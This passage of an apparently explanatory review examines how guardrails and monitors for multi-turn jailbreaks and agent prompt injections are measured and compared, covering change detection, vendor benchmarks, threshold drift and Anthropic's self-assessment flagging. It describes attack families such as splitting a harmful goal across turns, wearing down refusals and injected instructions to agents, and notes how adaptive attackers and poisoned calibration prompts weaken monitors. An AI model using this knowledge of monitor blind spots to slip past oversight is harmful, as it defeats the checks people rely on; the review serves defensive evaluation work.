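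A classifier that flags all 100 sessions at turn 1 has an F1 of 0.18 and perfect speed. Under the strict penalty, it would even beat detector A.

This score, like any score built on F1, also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the test had 9,000 harmless sessions instead of 90, and detector A still flagged 3.3% of them, its F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.06.

### Grooming and derailing discussions

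Similar measures are used to evaluate the detection of online grooming, where an adult gradually wins a child's trust to abuse them. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) counts an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if it comes at a turn labelled as risky. An alarm during harmless small talk gets no credit, even if the chat later becomes dangerous. This rule is close to interval credit, but the paper reports latency-weighted F1, which adds a speed term, so two correct alarms can receive different amounts of credit.

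In *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019), Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had a model forecast after each comment whether a civil online discussion would turn into personal attacks. They counted a discussion as flagged if any forecast was positive, which is the same rule most guardrail tests use to turn scores into a verdict. They then measured how far ahead of the attack the first warning came, which is the same quantity as SafeDream's lead.

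### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, originally for factory inspection. They assume that observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. They aim to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping false alarms rare.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

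S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log(p₁(x(t)) / p₀(x(t))))

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the observation x(t) before and after the change. The alarm comes at the first t where S(t) reaches a limit h. The true probabilities are rarely known for conversations, so a guardrail can replace the logarithm with the log-odds of its score s, log(s / (1 − s)), minus a reference value.

Suppose the log-odds average −3 on harmless turns and +1 on harmful ones. The usual reference value is halfway between them, at −1. On the eight-turn running example, the total grows like this:

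| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Log-odds + 1 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

With h = 3, the alarm comes at turn 6, one turn later than with a plain threshold of 0.5, but an isolated high score doesn't trigger CUSUM. For example, a session that scores 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 reaches a total of 1.8, which is below h. CUSUM can also catch a session that scores 0.45 at every turn, which a threshold of 0.5 would never flag, because the total would pass 3 at turn 4.

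SafeDream uses this form of CUSUM but describes the reference value as the average log-odds of harmless conversations. That choice is risky for long sessions because the total then has no tendency to return to zero and can drift upwards by chance. The sessions in SafeDream's main test average about five turns, so the test would barely show this drift.

The theory describes a detector by two numbers. The average run length is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes. The expected delay is the mean time from the change to the alarm. For large run lengths, no method can have a delay shorter than about

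ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change, measured in nats (one nat multiplies the odds of a change by about 2.7). Because of the logarithm, squaring the run length only doubles the minimum delay. The total can still be large for a conversation. If each harmful turn provided one nat, a run length of 800 turns would require a delay of nearly seven turns.

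Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to language models, though to made-up claims instead of harmful ones. He set several detectors to an average run length of 100 tokens and measured how soon each one noticed that a reply had started to include false claims:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
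| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting the rest of the reply, the delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. About two-thirds of the reduction in delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. If guardrails behave similarly, improving the classifier will help more than adding CUSUM to a weak one.

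### Where conversations don't fit the theory

The basic theory assumes observations are independent once we know whether the change has happened. Turns in a conversation aren't independent in this way, so if one suspicious message raises three scores in a row, CUSUM counts the same evidence three times. In Itkin's data, the formula for independent observations predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and a correction for dependence predicted about 126. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens, so neither prediction was accurate.

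The theory also assumes one abrupt and lasting change. An escalating attack has no sharp boundary, and a session that mixes harmful and harmless requests switches back and forth. With the reference value above, each typical harmless turn subtracts 2 from the total, so a few between harmful requests could cancel the accumulated evidence. Some attacks are harmful from the first turn and have no earlier period to compare with, and harmless sessions never change.

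Alarms raised before an attack begins need their own rule. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) defines delay as an average over cases with no alarm before the change. Applied to attacks, this definition would exclude every session the classifier flagged before the attack began, so a tester would have to report the share of those sessions separately.

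Short sessions make the average run length particularly misleading. Itkin's replies are about 120 tokens long, so with a run length of 100 tokens, about 70% of clean replies would trigger an alarm if false alarms came at random. Under the same assumption, a classifier with a run length of 100 turns would flag about 8% of harmless eight-turn sessions. Flagging only 1% would require a run length of about 800 turns.

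*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two alternatives to a minimum run length. One limits the chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of steps, and the other limits it over a whole stream of any length. If the fixed number is the length of a session, the first alternative is the session false-positive rate. The second suits conversations with no natural end, and e-valuator is designed to meet it. However, its guarantee depends on how accurately it estimates the behavior of safe and unsafe scores. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, on answers to mathematics problems, a version of e-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit when the limit was set to 5% and to 10%.

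*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the fixed-length approach to detect when a model's answers get worse during a long dialogue. It tests CUSUM and four other detectors, each at the most sensitive setting that keeps alarms on unchanged dialogues within a limit. An alarm counts as a detection if it comes within 33 turns after the change. A guardrail could use the same calibration but not the same smoothing, because each detector in the main version uses an average over the last 20 measured turns, and an eight-turn session would end before the first average could be computed.

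## What have comparisons of guardrails found?

The companies Highflame and Zscaler each compared their own classifier with well-known rivals, and each found its own the best. Other researchers have run comparisons with different attacks and measures. The results are hard to combine because the same guardrail can look excellent in one study and poor in another.

### Two companies test their own classifiers

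Albrethsen and colleagues at Highflame, which developed DeepContext, tested it and nine other systems on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless sessions. The jailbreaks came in equal numbers from six public collections, some written by people and some by automated attackers. DeepContext had the highest F1, at 0.84. Granite Guardian 3.3 and Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model that looks for the wording of known attacks, tied for second at 0.67.

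F1 doesn't show how many harmless sessions each system flagged, but recall and precision together do:

false alarms = attacks caught × (1 − precision) / precision

DeepContext's recall of 0.83 means that it caught about 174 attacks. With a precision of 0.86, it must also have raised about 28 false alarms, which is 3.5% of the 800 harmless sessions. The same calculation for all ten systems gives:

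| System | Recall | Precision | Implied session false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% |
| DeBERTa prompt-injection detector | 0.61 | 0.62 | 9.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano, prompted as a judge | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.54 | 0.63 | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 5.9% |
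| Amazon's prompt-attack guardrail | 0.40 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% |

The false-positive rates range from 1.8% to 19%, so the systems weren't compared at matched thresholds. This doesn't change the conclusion for most of the rivals, because five of them caught fewer attacks than DeepContext and raised more false alarms. Granite Guardian and GPT-5 Nano have nearly the same false-positive rate as DeepContext, so those two comparisons are fair, and DeepContext caught far more attacks than either.

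The comparison with Qwen3Guard is less clear, because Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.8% of harmless sessions, half as many as DeepContext. Qwen3Guard's recall and false alarm rate also depend on whether its "controversial" label counts as a flag. To compare the two properly, a tester would raise DeepContext's threshold until it also flagged 1.8% of harmless sessions, then measure its recall.

DeepContext's lead is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for its recall is about 77% to 87%, but familiarity with the data might explain part of it. Highflame trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, including other samples from three of the collections used in the test. Those three supplied 70 of the 210 attacks and 200 of the 800 harmless sessions. Even if DeepContext caught all 70 of those attacks, it would still have caught about 104 of the other 140, or 74%.

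Hu and colleagues at Zscaler ran a much larger test, with 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations. Their classifier summarises each message separately. A second network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words. They tested it against general language models prompted to detect jailbreaks:

| Classifier | Recall | Session false-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
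| Zscaler's classifier, threshold 0.5 | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.768 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three prompts, any one can flag | 47.1% | 5.8% | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three prompts, majority vote | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |

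Zscaler's classifier has both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate, so it ranks first however an operator weighs misses against false alarms. However, the comparison didn't include any dedicated guardrail, such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard.

The test also favors a classifier trained on similar data. Four public collections supplied 6,665 of the harmless test conversations (81%), and the ordinary harmless conversations in the training set came from the same four. Of the jailbreaks, 3,211 (55%) were generated, and the training set included several of the same strategies, such as slipping one harmful request into a long harmless chat. Hu and colleagues removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in its first or last user message, or in a run of two or more messages at either end. This keeps copies of training conversations out of the test, but the remaining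 conversations still have the style of their sources.

The rival models had no comparable training. The result is good evidence that training a fairly small classifier on a known range of attacks works better than prompting a large general model, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attacks.

### When a small model solves the test

Mishra and colleagues compared their own detectors with a general model on the first release of CRA-Bench. The test split had 120 attacks and 120 benign twins. They set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in separate validation data:

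| Detector | AUROC | Benign twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fused drift score | 0.598 | 67% |
| Simple network using each signal's highest value | 0.787 | 61% |
| CRA-Net, standard version | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the transcript | 1.000 | 0% |

CRA-Net, which reads the signals in sequence, did far better than the simple network, but it was trained on sessions from the same templates. GPT-4o-mini had only a prompt and still ranked every attack above every twin.

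GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its perfect score suggests that these sessions are easy for any model that can read them. In Highflame's test, by contrast, GPT-5 Nano, a later small model from the same company, caught only 55% of the jailbreaks. If a small general model gets every session in a test right, even a much better guardrail can only match its score.

Scores just below the maximum don't help much in comparing guardrails either. On a later version of CRA-Bench with five families of attack, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992. The test split had about 200 attacks and 200 twins. A single attack that scored below every twin would lower the AUROC by about 0.005, which is more than the gap between the two guardrails, so one unusual session could decide which ranks higher.

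An easy test is still useful for finding weak detectors. CRA-Bench revealed the weakness of the fused drift score, which would have looked nearly perfect on CoSafe. But ranking strong guardrails requires sessions that at least some of them get wrong. Keeping only the sessions that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong would make the test harder but unfair to GPT-4o-mini and to any guardrail that makes similar mistakes.

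Mishra and colleagues treat GPT-4o-mini as an upper limit rather than a practical guardrail because of its cost, its delay of one to three seconds, and the need to send transcripts to another company. Cost is the weakest of these objections, since checking a million sessions once each would cost about $300 at their estimate of $0.0003 per session. Checking after every turn would cost several times more, but would also show when the model first flagged the attack.

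### High recall, poor timing

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested 17 monitor configurations on their agent benchmark. Fourteen were prompted language models. The other three were Qwen3Guard and two versions of Llama Guard 4, one using the model's own harm categories and the other using a policy written for the benchmark.

These are the main results, with Gemma 4 as the model behind the prompted monitors and at most 10% of harmless sessions flagged.

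| Monitor | Splitting: recall | Splitting: timely share | Injection: recall | Injection: timely share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the current action, sees one message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Rates the current action, sees full prefix | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Rates the intent of all tasks, sees full prefix | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | – |
| Rates quotes picked from the prefix | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |
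| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 83.4% | 41.6% | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy | 89.5% | 45.9% | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.3% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

The splitting figures for Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard leave out the hard version, which places harmless requests between the harmful ones. The omission makes little difference to the comparison, because the hard version changed the prompted monitors' timely shares by at most five percentage points.

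The monitor with the best timing on splitting attacks makes two calls to the model. The first picks out at least five quotes that bear on whether the agent is acting suspiciously. The second rates those quotes alongside the user's opening message, without the rest of the conversation. This monitor still placed its first flag inside the window in only about half of the attacks.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the thresholds on separate harmless sessions, the first flags on splitting attacks fell as follows:

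| Monitor | Before the window | Inside | After | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Rates quotes | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Many of the intent monitor's early flags were on the user's request just before the window. When the researchers counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, nearly matching that of the monitor that rates actions using the same prefix.

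Most of the other early flags they inspected were on preparatory steps. A grace period, which also credits flags shortly before the window, shows how close the early flags came:

| Monitor | No grace | 1 message | 4 messages | 16 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates quotes | 49.5% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 85.7% |
| Rates action, full prefix | 43.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 82.8% |
| Rates action, one message | 33.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 70.1% |
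| Rates intent | 16.6% | 38.7% | 43.8% | 76.0% |

Most of the intent monitor's gain from a four-message grace period comes from the first message. A one-message grace period doesn't help the other monitors, because they score only the agent's messages and the message before the window is usually the user's. Even with four messages, the best monitor gets no credit on more than a third of attacks. Scores are much higher with a 16-message grace period, but the window is then so wide that they measure little more than recall.

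The type of attack also changes the ranking. The intent monitor has the highest recall on splitting attacks but no usable threshold on injections. Llama Guard 4 does well on splitting attacks but much worse on injections. Its AUROC on injections was 0.803 with its own categories and 0.802 with the benchmark's policy, so rewriting the policy didn't help. Pramod and colleagues think this is because the guardrails classify content by category, and no category covers an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave.

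A larger model helped mainly with injections. With the full prefix, switching the action monitor from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion-parameter version raised the timely share from 47% to 52% on splitting attacks and from 26% to 94% on injections.

### An earlier study of splitting attacks

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, who built the DecomposedHarm dataset in 2025, had already proposed a sequential monitor for splitting attacks. After each request, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that the goal is harmful. The system stops the session once the estimate reaches a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, the study compared ten models and found that a small model given worked examples or prompted to reason step by step beat reasoning models and cost much less.

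The DecomposedHarm study counted a flag as correct if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a flag on the opening request got full credit. Under that rule, the only benefit of waiting for clear evidence is avoiding flags on harmless sessions.

Pramod and colleagues ran nine of the study's prompts on their own benchmark. They also showed the monitors the results of tool calls and averaged five scores instead of using one, so the test wasn't an exact repeat. With Gemma 4, the basic prompt caught 94.4% of splitting attacks but had a timely share of only 13.6%. The high recall fits the earlier finding, and the low timely share comes from a stricter rule about when a monitor should raise a flag.

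The prompts with worked examples did worse than the earlier study suggests. With these prompts, Gemma 4 gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless sessions, so none of the four had a usable threshold at the 10% limit. With Qwen3.6, two of them had one. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore need retesting with another.

Step-by-step reasoning also had mixed results. With Gemma 4, it raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 but used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens. With Qwen3.6, it lowered AUROC slightly for all four prompts tested and used 38 to 113 times as many tokens. An operator would probably benefit more from changing what the monitor rates than from making it reason longer.

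### Does more history help?

The studies seem to disagree about whether a classifier should read the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns:

| Classifier | F1, full conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
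| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Pramod and colleagues found the opposite on splitting attacks. They had nine models rate the agent's current action, given either that message alone or the full prefix. Every model had a higher AUROC with the full prefix, by 0.023 to 0.066.

These results are compatible because the shorter inputs were different. Five turns cover most of a typical attack in Highflame's test, where the median length was seven turns, but a single message from a splitting attack may contain almost no evidence. Going from one message to several probably helps a lot, while going from five turns to the whole conversation may add more distraction than evidence. Neither study shows that five turns would be enough to detect an attack spread over thirty.

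The measures also differ. F1 depends on the threshold, so a longer input could lower F1 by shifting all the scores, even if the classifier still ranked attacks above harmless sessions. Adjusting the threshold for each input length would show whether the full conversation makes the classifier worse at telling the two apart.

How a classifier combines the conversation history may matter as much as how much history it has. A version of Hu and colleagues' classifier that averages the message summaries caught 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. The full version, which learns which messages to compare and which words to look back at, caught 92.1% and flagged 2.8%. Averaging gives one harmful message in a long chat very little weight, and 729 of the test attacks consist of a single harmful message inserted into an otherwise harmless conversation.

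### Why Qwen3Guard looks weak in one study and nearly perfect in another

Qwen3Guard has the widest range of results:

| Study | Version | Input | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrethsen and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | last five turns | jailbreaks from six collections | 36% recall, about 1.8% false positives |
| Pramod and colleagues | 8 billion | full prefix | splitting attacks | AUROC 0.897, 69% recall at up to 10% false positives |
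| Pramod and colleagues | 8 billion | full prefix | prompt injections | AUROC 0.634, 24% recall at up to 10% false positives |
| Mishra and colleagues | 0.6 billion | whole transcript | five families of generated attacks | AUROC 0.992 |

The smallest version has the best result, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. The tests themselves differ in several ways.

The most basic difference is that recall measures a guardrail's verdicts at one threshold, while AUROC measures how well its scores rank attacks above harmless sessions across all thresholds. Qwen3Guard's recall of 36% at a 1.8% false-positive rate in Highflame's test is compatible with an excellent ranking or a very poor one. If the 64% of attacks it missed scored above every harmless session that wasn't flagged, its AUROC could be as high as 0.99. If they scored below every harmless session, it could be as low as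 0.35.

Results also depend on the test data. The two rows from Pramod and colleagues use the same version of Qwen3Guard, kind of input and false-positive limit, but the AUROC falls from 0.897 to 0.634 when the attacks change. The generated attacks in CRA-Bench are even easier to detect, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 3 also rank them almost perfectly.

Differences in labeling probably also explain part of the gap. Qwen3Guard classifies content by whether it is unsafe, while a jailbreak collection may also include refused attempts as positives.

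A second test by Albrethsen and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran the same guardrails on JailbreakBench, a set of single harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects:

| Guardrail | Recall on single requests | Recall on multi-turn jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 95% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 86% | 42% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0% | 11% |

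Llama Guard 4 is designed to detect harmful content, and Llama Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect attacks. Llama Guard 4 does far better than Prompt Guard 2 on plain harmful requests but worse on multi-turn jailbreaks. The extra turns may explain some of that reversal, but buyers should still check whether a test counts harmful content or attempted attacks as positives. That choice can affect the score of even a model that understands text well. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell from 1.000 on CRA-Bench to 0.66 on CoSafe, where direct requests for harmful content count as negatives.

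One of Qwen3Guard's best results also contains an error. Mishra and colleagues report that it has an AUROC of 0.997 on three-turn CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats, but a false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall. These figures can't both be right, because if every threshold that catches at least 90% of attacks also flags every harmless chat, the AUROC can't exceed 0.95, even allowing for tied scores. Neither figure is a sound basis for choosing or rejecting Qwen3Guard until someone recomputes them from the scores.

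Similar figures can be just as misleading as conflicting ones when tests count catches differently. TurnGate caught about 82% of the attacks in its developers' recorded test, and DeepContext caught 83% in Highflame's. TurnGate's test doesn't count a flag after the closure turn as a catch, while Highflame's counts a flag at any point in the session.

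## Do the results hold on new attacks and real traffic?

A guardrail in a product will face attacks its developers didn't anticipate, and some attackers will change their approach after each block. Researchers have simulated this by rewording attacks, leaving whole kinds of attack out of training, updating the model behind a classifier, and letting the attacker adapt. Performance usually falls in these tests, and a threshold can stop working even when the classifier still ranks sessions well.

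### New wording

Mishra and colleagues suspected that CRA-Net had partly memorised the text of the CRA-Bench templates. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates, then regenerated the sessions with the same lengths and topics. This raised the number of different user texts from 1,197 to 3,359.

| Detector | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
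| CRA-Net, standard version | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| CRA-Net, adversarial version | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The standard version's AUROC fell most on splitting attacks, from 0.959 to 0.417, which is slightly worse than guessing. Mishra and colleagues recommend the adversarial version because its overall AUROC didn't change. However, its behaviour did change, since its AUROC on splitting attacks rose from 0.534 to 0.735. More varied training text may have helped, or the result may be due to chance in training.

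This test is also easier than it sounds, because Mishra and colleagues retrained CRA-Net on the paraphrased sessions, and the training and test sessions draw on the same pool of 675 texts. A stricter test would train CRA-Net on the original wording and use the paraphrases only for testing. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on the new version is less impressive because the model wrote the paraphrases itself.

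### New kinds of attack

To test CRA-Net on unfamiliar attacks, Mishra and colleagues left one family out of training and then scored all 400 sessions of that family. They did this first with three families and later with five, so the network trained on either two or four. These are the AUROCs of the standard version:

| Family left out | Two families in training | Four families in training |
|---|---|---|
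| Splitting | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Wearing down refusals | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Collecting facts about a person | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Fictional persona | – | 0.745 |
| Harmful request among harmless passages | – | 0.636 |
| Mean | 0.384 | 0.628 |

The two means cover different families. On the three families in both tests, the mean with four training families is 0.586, so the improvement is 0.20 rather than 0.24. Training on four families also used twice as many sessions, so some of the improvement could come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

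The means also hide the network's very poor results on some families. When it was trained on two families, its AUROC was far below 0.5 on two of the three, so it had learned cues that predicted the wrong label. Mishra and colleagues therefore don't claim that it works on unfamiliar families.

The adversarial version did slightly better with four training families, at 0.647, but only after the researchers weakened the adversarial part of the training. With the earlier setting, its mean was 0.465. If they chose the new setting by its score on the held-out families, 0.647 is a slight overestimate.

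A guardrail can perform worse on a new subject even when the attack method stays the same. Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry alone and tested it on cybersecurity, then did the reverse. Their timing score gives full credit for a block at the closure turn, partial credit for an earlier block and nothing for a miss. TurnGate scored 0.60 when trained on both subjects, 0.40 on unfamiliar cybersecurity conversations and 0.47 on unfamiliar chemistry ones. It blocked 17% of harmless conversations when trained on both subjects, 14% on unfamiliar cybersecurity and 26% on unfamiliar chemistry. The 0.60 score covers both subjects together, so part of each difference may come from one subject being harder than the other.

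### Human-written attacks and an old threshold

Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net on human-written attacks by combining the 750 attacks from CoSafe with 222 harmless ShareGPT chats. Every session has three user turns. The standard version of CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.919, even though it had trained only on generated sessions. Differences in style between the two collections may again have raised this score.

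Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored almost the same on the generated attacks, at 0.996 and 0.992. On the human-written attacks, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. A buyer who saw only the generated test results would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

The 0.997 still needs checking, though, because it is the figure that conflicts with Qwen3Guard's reported false-positive rate of 100% at 90% recall.

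CRA-Net's good ranking didn't carry over to its threshold. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 90% of generated attacks, and it caught only 20.7% of the human-written ones. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Test | Scores of attacks | Scores of harmless sessions | AUROC | Recall at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.0 | 100% |
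| New | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 1.0 | 33% |

All the scores fell by 0.25, so the order stayed the same but two attacks dropped below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch all three again without any false alarms.

CRA-Net's problem is harder to fix. At the old threshold, it flagged four of the 222 harmless chats, or 1.8%. A threshold that caught 90% of the human-written attacks would have flagged 36 of the harmless chats, or 16.2%. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 2% already has roughly the right threshold and would still miss four attacks in five. CRA-Net can miss this many despite an AUROC of 0.919 because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including ones far too high to use.

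Thresholds can also produce false positives on new data. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold for their fused drift score on CoSafe, where it flagged none of the negatives. When they applied it to 120 harmless ShareGPT chats, it flagged all of them.

### When the underlying model changes

Updating the assistant can also make a threshold wrong, even if users behave as before, because the update changes the activations that a probe reads. Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates.

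The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

These tests used single prompts. If errors were independent, the worst update would raise the share of harmless ten-message sessions that get flagged from about 10% to 81%. Errors within a real session are partly correlated, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

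Shire and Kim compared two ways to detect, without new labels, when a model update had doubled or halved the false-positive rate. A check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of these changes. The other check scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and estimated the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the scores. It detected 91.8% of the changes and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases.

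Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. This doesn't measure recall, which requires harmful examples.

The stored prompts also have to be free of harmful prompts. If an attacker slips ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a set of 1,000, a threshold that flags the top 1% of the set will fall among those ten scores, too high to catch most other attacks. When Shire and Kim tried this, the reset probes flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

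### Users who adapt

Repeated attempts alone could explain the rise in successful attacks during TurnGate's live test, although a live attacker can also learn from each block. If each of the five rounds independently had the first round's 26% chance of success, attackers would achieve 78% of their goals. The actual figure was just under 68%, perhaps because TurnGate defends consistently well against some goals. An operator could reduce the number of rounds by suspending accounts after repeated blocks, though an attacker with several accounts could regain some of those rounds.

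Another option is to hide the flag from users. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess each conversation just after it replies. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The assessment needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Users don't see the assessment and it doesn't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

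Some experimental evidence supports the choice not to block. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which message caused a block and try variations until one got through. Silent flags don't reveal this, but they don't stop the harmful reply either, so Anthropic still needs other classifiers to block requests.

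### When another classifier supplies the answers

Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of those marked high priority.

The 78% would be ordinary recall if the stronger classifier made no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 700. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 546. It could flag none, some or all of the other 300, so its true recall could be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

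The stronger classifier's false alarms cause a different error, because self-assessment is penalized for correctly ignoring them. If the stronger classifier also decides which conversations are harmless, any misuse that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. Some real misuse is probably miscounted this way, since Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

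Training may also make the self-assessments agree more with the reference classifier. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger Claude model wrote the training examples for self-assessment and that later training rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier uses the same model or a similar one, some of the agreement comes from the trained model learning to imitate it, including its mistakes.

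Anthropic also tested self-assessment on kinds of harm that it had left out of this training. With all fraud examples removed, self-assessment still caught between 80% and just over 90% of fraud cases, according to 凤凰网. This test isn't equivalent to CRA-Net's test on unfamiliar families, which had far worse results. Claude's general training had included text about fraud, while CRA-Net takes only numerical signals as input and had no other way to learn about the missing attacks.

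The same article describes tests on models of four sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would perform on a smaller one.

A 1% false-positive rate would still produce a huge number of alerts on Anthropic's traffic. To make them manageable, the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. This should filter out many isolated errors, but large customers need a different standard from small ones because they accumulate more false flags. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, although only some would be high priority.

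### Refusals on production traffic

For classifiers that block replies, the refusal rate is the easiest production figure to collect. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reported in early 2025 that Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on production traffic. The later system that Cunningham and colleagues describe has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 3,800 extra refusals for the first system and 500 refusals for the second.

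Some of those refusals are correct, so the newer system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of traffic. If that rate is per exchange and errors are independent, up to about 1% of harmless 20-turn sessions would contain a refusal.

The refusal rate also differs from the flag rate. As Anthropic explains, a flag from the first stage of the newer system doesn't cause a refusal by itself, so that stage can raise many more false alarms than users notice. To compare two systems, a tester needs to know which stage each figure describes.

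A low average doesn't rule out silly mistakes on ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5's safety filters switched a conversation to a weaker model after the question "What is protein?" The question later worked normally. Because the system responds to a flag by changing models, a count of refusals alone would not have included this interruption.

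### Estimating recall when nobody knows the misses

Measuring recall in deployment is much harder than counting refusals, because nobody has a list of the harmful sessions that the classifier missed. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports on a detector of dangerous activity by AI agents, which the company tested on its own internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
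|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Possible | 2 |
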